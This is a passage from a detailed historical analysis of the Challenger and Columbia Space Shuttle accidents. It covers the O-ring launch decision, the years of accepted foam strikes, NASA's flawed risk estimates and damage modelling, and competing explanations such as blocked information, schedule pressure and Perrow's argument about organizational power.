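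Lund later tried to explain his reversal to the commission. He said that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening the engineers found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Boisjoly gave the same account. Mason, however, said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch and described the temperature evidence as inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

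At Kennedy, McDonald kept arguing during the break and after the call ended. He could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F when it understood the motor's qualified range to be 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy answered that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald considered that absurd, because hours of extreme cold would chill the joints but barely cool such a large mass of propellant. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

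Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. They discussed the rough seas that were keeping the booster recovery ships away from their station, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy defended the omission by saying that the seals were a Level III matter, which Marshall and Thiokol had resolved and which broke no launch rule. At about 5 a.m. the two men told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold and that the company now recommended launching. Lucas did not pass this on to Aldrich or Moore because he was outside that reporting line. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers almost unanimously opposed the flight.

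Aldrich, Moore, Kennedy Space Center director Richard Smith and launch director Gene Thomas told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The calculated temperature of the joints at liftoff was 31°F.

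## How foam strikes came to be accepted, 1981 to 2003

The Shuttle violated its debris requirements on its first flight and, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, on every flight after that. One rule required designers to keep any part of the vehicle from shedding ice or other material that could endanger the crew or the mission, or slow preparations for the next flight. A second rule, for the External Tank alone, allowed nothing to come off the tank's "critical zone" on the pad or during the climb except insulation that wore away normally as it heated up.

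The heat shield's impact limit of 0.006 foot-pounds made sense only if the tank met these requirements. For the carbon panels along the wings, that limit meant essentially no impact resistance, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

After Columbia's maiden flight in April 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had known how much debris the tank would shed, they would have had "a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight." Over the life of the program, Orbiters returned with an average of 143 divots in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Ice, launch-pad hardware and orbital debris caused some of this damage, but the CAIB attributed most of it to foam. Pictures exist for 79 missions, and they show the tank losing foam on 65 of them.

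NASA's managers took foam seriously in the early years. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the program manager in Houston, cited a foam problem to the Rogers Commission as an example of how carefully the program handled risk. Pieces up to a foot long had come off a series of four or five tanks and damaged one Orbiter significantly. NASA put a camera on the next flight, confirmed where the foam came from, and discussed with Rockwell, the Orbiter's builder, what would be acceptable. Aldrich approved of Rockwell's caution. But the discussions he described were about repairs to the Orbiter, and foam continued to come off the tanks.

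### Foam losses from the bipod ramp

Investigators know of seven flights on which foam came off the left bipod ramp. Nobody ever saw a loss from the right ramp, which a liquid oxygen line partly shields from the airflow.

| Flight and launch date | Foam lost from the left ramp | What NASA did about it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after repairs to the Orbiter |
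| STS-32R, January 1990 | Edge of a divot 28 inches across | In-Flight Anomaly, closed with vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies, closed with conflicting labels |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 3 by 1 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | An "action," not an In-Flight Anomaly |
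| STS-107, January 2003 | About 20 inches long | Hit Columbia's left wing |

After STS-7, the Program Requirements Control Board, which ruled on anomalies for the whole program, labeled the foam loss an In-Flight Anomaly. At the next Flight Readiness Review, the Orbiter's managers reported that technicians had repaired the tiles. This closed the anomaly, although the repair left the next tank just as likely to shed foam. Neither the review documents nor the readiness certificate mentioned correcting the foam loss.

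After STS-32R, NASA's engineers suspected that gas trapped in voids under the foam had expanded and popped pieces off, so they poked small vent holes in the surrounding foam to let the gas escape. NASA was still studying that explanation in 2003, when experiments for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggested that other mechanisms might be involved.

The foam from STS-50 left a gouge 9 inches long, 4.5 inches wide and half an inch deep, the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history. Two offices opened separate anomalies and closed them with different arguments. Two days before the next launch, the Integration Office at Johnson, which dealt with the effects of one part of the Shuttle on another, called the damage an "accepted flight risk," which by NASA's definitions meant accepting a known danger. In Integration Hazard Report 37, the office noted that the damage was shallow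 and blamed poor venting. The External Tank Project at Marshall wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue," which under the same definitions meant that there was no danger to accept.

NASA discovered the foam losses from the bipod ramp on STS-52 and STS-62 only when the CAIB asked it to review all its pictures. Inspectors had counted 290 hits on Columbia's tiles after STS-52, more than usual, but nobody had connected them with the ramp.

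Five of the seven losses happened on Columbia's flights, which the CAIB at first found suspicious. It eventually attributed the pattern to differences in camera coverage, because NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30. This probably explains most of the pattern. Columbia made a little over a third of the flights with pictures, so its expected share was two or three of the seven losses. Five is high, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

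### Debris from other places

The worst debris damage before Columbia's last flight occurred on STS-27R in December 1988, when debris from a booster struck Atlantis about 85 seconds after launch. Mission Control had the crew inspect the tiles with a camera on the robotic arm, and the commander, Hoot Gibson, later said the Orbiter "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun." After the landing, inspectors counted 707 dings, 298 of them larger than an inch. One tile was missing, but by luck it had covered a thick aluminum plate over an antenna. Gibson told the CAIB that without the plate, the heat of reentry might have burned through.

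Engineers traced the debris to insulation on the right booster's nose cap. NASA switched to an improved material to remove this likely cause and closed the problem. The team that studied the damage also urged the program to seek design changes that would eliminate other sources of debris or limit the damage from them. It observed that attention to tile damage rose and fell with the severity of the latest case, and that better records would make trends easier to follow. According to the CAIB, NASA did not improve its monitoring.

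From 1990, reviewers described foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it mattered because repairs took time between flights. In January 1992 the tank on STS-42 lost two pieces of foam 8 to 12 inches across. Marshall said in later reviews that the foam loss was "not a safety-of-flight" concern. In March, STS-45 became the first mission NASA launched with a foam anomaly from the previous flight still open.

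STS-45 returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on the front of its right wing, the larger measuring 1.9 by 1.6 inches. NASA closed the anomaly as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris," although its safety office was still worried two days before the next launch. Laboratory staff later found steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel but could not say where the metal had come from. Nothing links the gouges to foam, but they showed that debris could damage panels that managers would treat in 2003 as nearly immune to it.

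By 1993 the standard of proof had dropped further. The Program Requirements Control Board closed foam anomalies from STS-56 and STS-58 partly because it considered the losses "in-family," or within the range seen on earlier flights.

NASA reacted more strongly after STS-87 in November 1997, when inspectors found 308 hits on Columbia, 109 of them larger than an inch. Popcorn-sized bits of foam had come off the panels where the boosters attach to the tank. Engineers traced the unusually early shedding to a new foam-expanding gas that NASA had adopted to cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons. The change did not affect the bipod ramps, because workers still sprayed those by hand with foam made with the old gas.

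The External Tank Project thinned the foam on those panels and added vent holes over nine missions, all flown with the anomaly still open. After STS-101, the control board closed it because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level." Shedding had been at roughly that level before STS-87, when it already violated the debris requirement.

NASA also had an outside estimate of the danger. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck calculated that a failure of the tiles would destroy an Orbiter on about one mission in 1,000. They attributed roughly 40 percent of that risk to debris and found that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the risk. NASA wrote to them two years later to praise the work but, in the CAIB's view, never made full use of it. The estimate covered only the tiles, so it did not include a strike on a wing panel like the one that destroyed Columbia.

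### STS-112 and the open "action"

Thirty-three seconds after Atlantis launched on STS-112 on 7 October 2002, a corner of the left bipod ramp broke off and hit the ring that attached a booster to the tank, leaving a dent about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's foam. The Intercenter Photo Working Group, the specialists who examined launch pictures, recommended that NASA classify the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as it had every earlier bipod loss it had noticed.

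The Program Requirements Control Board decided against opening an anomaly. Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle program manager, chaired the meeting, and Linda Ham, who would run the Mission Management Team during Columbia's last flight, attended. Dittemore instead assigned the External Tank Project an "action" to find the cause of the foam loss and propose a correction.

NASA could launch the next mission before an assigned action was complete. The project's explanation for the foam loss was due on 5 December, almost four weeks after the planned launch of the next mission, STS-113. NASA later moved the deadline past the planned return of Columbia, so it had scheduled two flights before the explanation was due.

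### The flight rationale of 31 October 2002

The tank project still had to explain at the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 why it was safe to fly. Jerry Smelser, the project's manager, presented two slides. Before giving his rationale for flight, he claimed that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue and that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp. NASA knew of four by then, so he had apparently left out the one on STS-112.

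| Smelser's argument | Problem with it |
|---|---|
| The way workers finished the ramp had not changed since STS-54, which used tank 51. | False. The ramp's design changed with tank 76. |
| Foam had not yet caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, including three with known ramp losses. | It relied on past luck and included no analysis of what a large piece could do. |
| Design, process and equipment had not changed over the last 60 tanks. | False for the same reason, since tank 76 was one of the 60. |
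| Workers with more than 20 years' experience had finished every ramp, using validated methods. | This included the ramp that had just failed on STS-112. |
| Inspection and handling had not changed. | The same inspections had passed the STS-112 ramp. |
| A loss was no more and no less likely than on earlier flights. | It was therefore just as likely as before. |
| The tank was safe to fly, with no new concerns and no added risk. | This did not follow, because nobody had established the existing risk. |

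The two false statements would have been poor arguments even if true, since an unchanged ramp would presumably keep losing foam at the same rate. The CAIB called the whole rationale "seriously flawed" and found no engineering analysis behind it.

The appeal to past flights was the only part of the argument that addressed what foam might do to the Orbiter, and it rested on very little evidence. If one ramp loss in five destroyed the Shuttle, three losses in a row would still be harmless about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The three safe landings that Smelser cited therefore could not rule out even a risk that high.

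NASA Headquarters' safety office estimated a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area on STS-113. The CAIB describes the estimate as part of the October review, but its endnote cites a version of the safety report dated 7 November, prepared for the Mission Management Team's prelaunch meeting.

The safety office based its figure on the rate of bipod losses over 61 flights. It made three mistakes:

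- It treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed, although only the left one ever had.
- It started counting after the last known loss before STS-112, which excluded the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50.
- It counted flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss.

Counting one loss among the 122 ramps on 61 flights gives a rate of 0.8 percent, which would explain the 99 percent. The effect of each correction is easy to work out:

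| What is counted | Calculation | Chance of a loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Both ramps on 61 flights | 1 ÷ 122 | 0.8 percent per ramp |
| Left ramp only | 1 ÷ 61 | 1.6 percent |
| All losses known in October 2002, on flights with usable pictures | 4 ÷ 71 | 5.6 percent |
| The same, plus the two losses nobody had noticed | 6 ÷ 71 | 8.5 percent |
| The CAIB's count, including Columbia's last flight | 7 ÷ 72 | 9.7 percent |

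NASA could have calculated a rate of 5.6 percent from what it already knew, and 8.5 percent by examining its own pictures carefully. The difference matters most over a series of launches. At 1 percent per flight, the chance of at least one foam loss in ten flights is just under 10 percent. At the CAIB's rate, it is about 64 percent. The chance of losing a Shuttle, which the safety office had not estimated, also depends on where the foam goes and how hard it hits.

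Some reviewers objected, including Bryan O'Connor, NASA's associate administrator for safety, who questioned both Hazard Report 37 and Smelser's rationale. Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson, later wrote that the tank project's staff were "severely wire brushed" for claiming that foam had never been a safety issue, and that O'Connor had asked for a hazard assessment. The participants agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight" issue, and signed the certificate.

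With the new label, NASA was more honest because it acknowledged a danger. But by its own definition, an accepted risk had to be fully understood and unlikely to recur. The tank project was still trying to find the cause, and this ramp had now shed foam on at least four flights. Nobody updated Hazard Report 37, which dated from 1992, and no NASA procedure required an update after an anomaly. The program changed nothing on the tanks for the next two flights.

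STS-113 launched at night and NASA got no pictures of the ramp, so nobody knows whether it shed foam.

### Why Columbia's own review did not mention foam

The documents for the STS-107 readiness review contain no discussion of the foam loss on STS-112. Program rules required the review to cover unresolved In-Flight Anomalies but not open actions, and Dittemore had classified the loss as an action in October. The CAIB thought the managers should have raised it anyway, because the action was still open and its deadline had slipped.

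This was a serious gap in a review meant to be thorough, because the reviewers' powers were of little use on a subject that nobody presented. Jefferson Howell, the director of Johnson Space Center, described the review at a public hearing transcribed in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003). He said its members went through every aspect of the mission about two weeks before each launch. He compared his role to that of a company director, with the right to question anyone who gave a briefing, a vote, and a signature on the flight certificate.

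### The strike and the requests for pictures

The photo specialists noticed the strike on 17 January, the day after Columbia's launch. They had never seen such a large piece of foam hit an Orbiter so late in the climb, and they could not see the damage. Of the three camera sites that could have recorded the impact, one had lost track of the Shuttle, one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and one showed only the top of the wing. Bob Page, who led the specialists, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy, to look into having the military photograph the wing in orbit.

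That afternoon, before anyone had done an analysis, senior managers at NASA and United Space Alliance decided the matter could wait until after the holiday weekend. United Space Alliance was the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations, and one of its technical managers wrote that the carbon panels were "extremely resilient" to impacts. Engineers at Boeing worked through the weekend anyway.

United Space Alliance initially classified the strike as out of family, which should have led to a "Tiger Team" with defined duties under the program's managers. Instead, the engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team, which had little direction except a deadline of 24 January. Rodney Rocha, Johnson's chief engineer for the heat shield, was its NASA co-chair. On 21 January the team agreed that it needed better pictures, and Rocha e-mailed Shack to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside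 help. He sent the request through Johnson's engineering division, not the mission's chain of command, and mission managers later treated the pictures as something engineers wanted but did not need. A contractor manager, Bob White, separately asked Lambert Austin, the head of Shuttle integration, what it would take to get pictures.

On the morning of 22 January, Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, and the military began to plan. Austin told Ham, who asked several senior managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said they did not, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said publicly that she had not known the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures, but she had not asked its members.

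Managers gave several reasons for not having the military photograph the wing. Ham was concerned that turning Columbia to expose the wing would interrupt its experiments, and she and others thought the pictures would be too poor to show small damage. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and the CAIB found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

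The engineers learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. When investigators later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they wanted for assessing it. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible," then printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He told the CAIB that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

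### A damage model used outside its range

Without pictures, the team depended on Crater, an equation that engineers had adapted from work on micrometeoroids during the Apollo program. They normally used it to judge whether small bits of debris, usually ice, would damage the tiles. It estimates how deep a projectile will penetrate:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

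Here p is the depth of the hole. L, d and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density, and V is its velocity perpendicular to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. For projectiles of the same shape, material and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

Engineers had checked the Crater equation against tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. A Boeing engineer used it on the piece of foam that struck Columbia, which was estimated at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The piece was 6 inches thick, three times the equation's upper limit. NASA had never tested larger debris because engineers did not believe it could hit the Orbiter, even though a 26-inch piece of the bipod ramp had come off in 1992.

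The Boeing engineer had formal training in Crater but had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing was moving this work from California to Houston, and neither he nor his colleagues consulted the more experienced analysts in California.

The Crater equation predicted a hole deeper than the tile itself. The team discounted this result because engineers considered the equation conservative after it overestimated the damage in the small tests. They also knew that it ignored the tile's denser, stronger lower layer. Both points were true, but neither showed how accurate the equation was for a block of foam 400 times larger than anything in the tests.

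For the wing's carbon panels, the team used a similar equation based on 1984 tests with ice. It predicted that a piece striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the panels. Of 15 possible paths for the foam, one led to the panels, at an angle of 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team concluded that it would not break through at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this conclusion, but the team did no further analysis of the panels. Both equations had predicted a possible breach, and the engineers had relied on judgment to dismiss both results.

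### The managers' verdict

The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day but met only five times in 16 days. On 21 January, at its first meeting after the holiday, Ham said that the strike was "not really a factor during the flight" because they could do little about it. She was more interested in whether the rationale for flying after STS-112 had been sound, since the next mission would depend on it. Later that morning she reread Smelser's slides and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." She and Dittemore had both attended the October review, and neither had challenged Smelser there.

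The next day Ham asked Austin and another manager whether they could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Austin answered "NO" and said that a strike could lead to a structural failure or a burn-through, naming the carbon wing panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom the managers trusted, agreed that a large enough piece could destroy the Orbiter but expected only a shallow gouge. He was not an expert on the carbon panels. Senior managers therefore knew that foam could be deadly but accepted Schomburg's guess that this piece had caused only minor damage.

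On 23 January a flight director e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the foam strike so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He told them that NASA had seen the same thing on other flights and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry."

The Debris Assessment Team presented its results early on 24 January to a room so full that people stood in the hallway. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside the range of its test data. They also concluded that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room, summarized the work for Ham's team without the charts. He reported "a lot of uncertainty" and possible significant tile damage, but no burn-through. Ham asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only," and he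 said it would. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis, and the meeting's minutes did not mention the strike.

The engineers did not formally dissent. On 26 January, after Boeing finished analyzing a last case involving the landing gear door, Rocha wrote to his managers that there was no safety-of-flight issue. When a manager questioned him and several colleagues the next day, they all agreed with that conclusion, although most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures. At Langley Research Center in Virginia, Bob Daugherty worried that a breach could burst the tires, and he ran simulations of a landing with two flat tires. He shared the favorable results widely but sent the worst scenario only to his managers and a few engineers at Johnson. On 29 January, officials at Headquarters discussed a final offer of military help. William Readdy, who ran human spaceflight, accepted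 it only on the condition that it did not interfere with the mission, and no pictures were taken.

Ham's belief that nothing could be done was probably wrong. At the CAIB's request, NASA studied what would have been possible if a spacewalk on the fifth day had revealed the hole. By resting and limiting their activity, the crew could have made the carbon dioxide filters last until 15 February. Technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. The crew would then have crossed to Atlantis in spacesuits. NASA called the plan challenging but feasible, though it left only five days to spare and would have exposed another crew to the same danger from foam. Repairing the wing in orbit by stuffing scrap metal and a bag of frozen water into the hole looked much riskier.

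### Firing foam at a wing

After the accident, many people still doubted that light foam could have broken the wing. The CAIB tested the idea at the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio, Texas, where engineers fired foam from a gas-powered gun at parts of a heat shield. Scott Hubbard, a board member and the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, oversaw the tests.

The foam tests began with the tiles, and The Washington Times (2003) reported that five shots in early May did so little damage that Hubbard ruled out the landing gear door as the site of the breach. Schomburg had been roughly right about tiles, and the Debris Assessment Team had focused much of its effort on an area that the foam probably could not have breached.

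The engineers next tested the wing's front edge, at first with fiberglass panels in place of the real ones. According to a briefing published by SpaceRef, they chose a 1.67-pound block of foam moving at 775 feet per second as the best match for the accident. Such a block carries about 15,600 foot-pounds of energy, some 2.6 million times the limit in the heat shield's specification. A glancing blow transfers only part of that energy to the panel, but that part is still far above the limit.

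On 6 June, investigators fired foam at real carbon panels for the first time, Graham Warwick reported. The foam cracked one panel. Several investigators had expected a large hole, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), and were not sure the crack would have let in enough hot gas to destroy the Orbiter.

In the shot on 7 July, the foam punched a hole about 16 inches across, which surprised the testers. Hubbard said they had established the "direct cause" of the accident, Warwick reported. The difference between the two shots showed how hard the damage was to predict. In the findings published by Spaceflight Now, the CAIB noted that the result could vary greatly with the foam's size, its orientation and where it hit. The CAIB also found the panels "remarkably tough," far stronger than the specification required, so the managers' confidence in them had some basis. But NASA had never tested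 the panels against a piece of foam this large.

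## The view that managers failed: blocked information and schedule pressure

The best-known explanation of the Challenger accident is that managers failed at their jobs, but people who hold this view disagree about how. Some think mid-level managers kept bad news from the people at the top. Others think the managers had the information but misjudged it, and the harshest critics think managers put the schedule and the contract ahead of the crew's safety.

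### A launch decision made without the facts

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know enough to make the decision. They were unaware of the recent O-ring problems, of Thiokol's original advice not to launch below 53°F, and of the engineers' continuing opposition after the company reversed that advice. They also did not clearly understand that Rockwell, the Orbiter's builder, was worried about ice on the launch pad. The commission wrote that it was "highly unlikely" that they would have launched on 28 January if they had known all this.

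The readiness reviews and the launch constraint on the nozzle joint should have brought the O-rings to these officials' attention, but did not. The task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers working on the seals could also have informed them, but it did not report to Arnold Aldrich's office in Houston.

Individual choices on the evening before the launch also mattered. Judson Lovingood suggested that William Lucas, Marshall's director, and James Kingsbury, its head of science and engineering, join the main teleconference. Before it began, Stanley Reinartz went to see both men at a motel and told them about Thiokol's concerns, but he did not recall passing on the suggestion.

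The Rogers Commission thought this was typical of Marshall, whose managers tended to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice at Marshall's urging, and that their motive was "to accommodate a major customer."

In its chapter "The Silent Safety Program," the commission described how weak NASA's safety offices had become since the Moon landings. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The chief engineer at Headquarters, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20, but only two worked on the Shuttle's safety and reliability, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. At Marshall, the safety office reported to the engineering organization whose work it was supposed to check, and it lost staff as the number of flights rose. The commission found little or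 no analysis of trends in the O-ring damage. Such analysis was probably the most useful thing an independent office could have contributed, since the reviews mostly considered the damage one flight at a time.

The commission also thought NASA was trying to fly too often. NASA had declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and one early plan called for a mission every week. By 1985 the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, but the commission doubted that NASA could have flown that many.

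### Years of poor technical decisions

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (October 1986) drew on the Rogers Commission's evidence and on ten hearings with 60 witnesses. The committee agreed with most of the commission's findings but wrote that the underlying problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years," not "poor communication or inadequate procedures." It blamed "top NASA and contractor personnel, who failed to act decisively" as the trouble with the joints grew worse.

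| Question | Rogers Commission | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| What was the main failure? | Important information did not reach the people who decided. | Managers had the information but did not grasp how serious it was. |
| Would better-informed officials have stopped the launch? | Very probably. | There was no evidence that news of the teleconference would have changed the outcome. |
| Were the review procedures adequate? | No system made every level consider launch constraints and waivers. | The reviews were thorough and gave ample opportunity to raise hardware problems. |
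| Did managers hold back information? | Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. | There was no evidence that middle managers suppressed anything they themselves thought significant. |

The House committee had good evidence in the briefing of 19 August 1985, at which Thiokol and Marshall gave Headquarters the history of the O-ring damage. Nobody suggested grounding the Shuttle, and NASA settled on a 27-month repair program and kept flying. The committee also pointed out that Thiokol had had a year since flight 51-C to request a minimum launch temperature through the normal reviews.

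Nobody can know what Aldrich or Jesse Moore would have done with a full account of the teleconference. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said he would not have launched, but he said so after the accident. The handling of the ice is better evidence, because it shows how these officials treated a warning that did reach them. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell told NASA that it could not predict how the ice would behave, and Aldrich approved the launch anyway. The House committee called this decision imprudent, and analysis after the flight indicated that ice had traveled far enough to hit the Shuttle.

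This makes the Rogers Commission's "highly unlikely" look too confident. But Rockwell had not flatly refused to support the launch, and a clear refusal from a contractor might have carried more weight. By the time Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy telephoned Aldrich that night, Thiokol's official advice was to launch. Aldrich would probably have gone ahead if they had told him only that Thiokol had been worried and was now satisfied, so he needed to hear that the engineers still disagreed.

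The House committee also found that schedules and cost had received "a higher priority than flight safety." This seems to conflict with its main conclusion, because managers who did not understand the danger could not have knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety. Both claims can be true if the schedule made managers more willing to believe that the joint was safe. The committee seems to have thought something like this, since it wrote that the pressure to fly had undoubtedly harmed attitudes toward safety.

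### Boisjoly's and McDonald's accounts

Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, who argued hardest against the launch, thought pressure from NASA had overcome Thiokol's engineering judgment. McDonald called Robert Ebeling back with the temperature forecast and asked him to involve Robert Lund, because this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision." By the end of the night, four managers had made the decision without polling the engineers.

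Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that "management was under a lot of pressure to launch." He agreed with a colleague that the engineers at the meeting had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Richard Feynman pointed out that they could not have met this standard. Five of the six field joints held on Challenger's last flight, so a prediction that all six would fail would have been wrong.

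When a commissioner asked where the pressure had come from, Boisjoly cited the comments from Marshall and Kennedy on the telephone line. He said he could not speak for Thiokol's managers, and he accepted their right to listen to engineers and then decide. His testimony is strong evidence of how the meeting went, but only indirect evidence of what the managers were thinking. Lund and Jerald Mason remembered their final discussion as unemotional and rational. Lund said the objections from Mulloy and George Hardy had made him wonder what he had missed, and that Mulloy had then presented a "very strong and forthright rationale." Lund could have changed his mind because of customer pressure, the argument itself, or both.

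Both men became public critics of the decision. At a closed session of the commission on 10 February 1986, McDonald spoke up from the audience to reveal that Thiokol had recommended against launching below 53°F, a fact NASA's managers had not volunteered. Thiokol moved both men to lesser duties after they testified, and restored McDonald only after protests from the commission and Congress. In a 1987 paper, Boisjoly described the private meeting as unethical and blamed intimidation by the customer, NASA. McDonald made a similar case in a 2009 memoir.

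The contract gave Thiokol a reason to please NASA. The company was the only supplier of the booster motors and was negotiating its next order while NASA considered a second supplier. But a booster failure would hurt the company far more than a delayed launch, so the contract explains the reversal only if Thiokol's managers thought a failure was unlikely.

### Perrow's argument about power

In the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory, a "normal accident" happens when small failures combine in ways nobody expects and spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. Challenger does not fit this theory well because people had known about the faulty joint for years. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, notes that Perrow himself did not count it as a normal accident.

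In the afterword to a later edition of his book, Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, argued against Diane Vaughan's view that people in the program had come to see the damage as normal. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Discussions of safety usually deal with technique, management and working conditions. They rarely ask how important efficiency should be in a dangerous system, who has the power to make it a goal, or how much that goal adds to the pressure for production.
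2. Vaughan explained the launch through bureaucratic routine. In doing so she ignored reports of waste and corruption at NASA and played down accounts critical of the managers, including those of Boisjoly and McDonald.
3. The pressure to launch surprised the engineers. They "fumbled the ball" and did not arrange the data from all the launches in a way that would have made the effect of temperature hard to dispute.
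4. They still objected forcefully, and managers used their authority to overcome the objections.
5. People who had left the organization described the night in these terms. Together with other evidence in Vaughan's own book, this showed that the launch was "the exercise of organizational power."

Perrow thought that a cultural explanation of the launch left out too much. His argument is most convincing about the half hour in which Thiokol reversed its recommendation. Habit does not easily explain the reversal, because the engineers had broken with habit by recommending a delay. According to Mason, the managers heard one point that had not come across clearly before, which was that an O-ring had sealed in a test after losing 0.125 inch. But that test was already part of the case for flying and provided little evidence about the effect of cold.

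Perrow exaggerated some details. He wrote that the engineers pounded tables and that managers told them to take off their engineering hats. In Boisjoly's testimony, Mason made the remark about hats to Lund, a vice president, and the two engineers who were still objecting gave up when nobody would listen. Senior people still used their power to decide whose opinion counted, though more quietly than Perrow described.

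Power explains less about the earlier flights. Thiokol's own engineers had called the damage acceptable after 51-C, and Boisjoly, the program's most determined critic, told the Rogers Commission that he had a "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances." He had accepted flying with the joint in warmer weather because he was relying on the secondary ring to seal early in ignition, which he feared it could not do in the cold.

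Other scholars have since made Perrow's complaint about safety research in general. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, argued that explaining disasters by culture hides conflicts of interest and often shifts responsibility onto workers with little authority. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, criticized an analysis of the Shuttle accidents that ended by asking engineers to speak up, under threat of losing their licenses if they failed to prevent harm. Such advice does not reduce the authority of the people in charge. The objection fits the teleconference, where Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson spoke up repeatedly without changing the outcome.

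Allinson went further and argued that NASA had not put safety first in the Shuttle program. He gave these examples:

- NASA chose Thiokol although its proposal ranked last of four for engineering design.
- It removed escape rockets from the Orbiter to save weight.
- It did not tell the crew about the engineers' warnings.

Allinson answered the defense that Marshall's managers had broken no reporting rule by arguing that "urgent conditions cry out for rules to be violated." The House committee thought escape during the climb was infeasible, which weakens his example about the rockets. His example about the crew is harder to answer, because they were taking a risk that others had discussed for hours without them.

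### The schedule before Challenger

The House committee found ample evidence that the schedule was straining the program. Workers preparing the Shuttles went weeks without a day off and worked consecutive 11- and 12-hour days, and fatigue contributed to an incident that endangered flight 61-C. A shortage of spare parts forced them to take components from one Orbiter for another more often than ever before. NASA's contracts mostly rewarded low cost and on-time delivery. The committee accepted that Congress shared the blame with the White House, since both had wanted the Shuttle to launch most of the non-communist world's payloads at a competitive price.

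A rate of 24 flights a year, or one every 15 days, would have made the reviews less useful whatever the managers' motives. Workers did not open the badly burned nozzle joint from 51-B until 57 days after launch, and at that rate three more Shuttles would have flown by then. Even at the actual rate, Challenger's final review took place three days after 61-C lifted off, which left almost no time to learn from 61-C's boosters.

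There is weaker evidence that the schedule decided the launch itself. Mulloy's remark about waiting until April shows that he was thinking about delay, but he made it to argue against a new temperature rule. The Rogers Commission questioned the key participants under oath about rumors of pressure from outside NASA and concluded that there had been no such pressure.

NASA had also postponed the mission several times, most recently because of the wind. Managers would accept a delay when conditions broke a launch rule, so a strong crosswind postponed a launch automatically. Because no rule covered the temperature of the O-rings, the engineers had to persuade managers to delay.

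### Node 2 and the station crew

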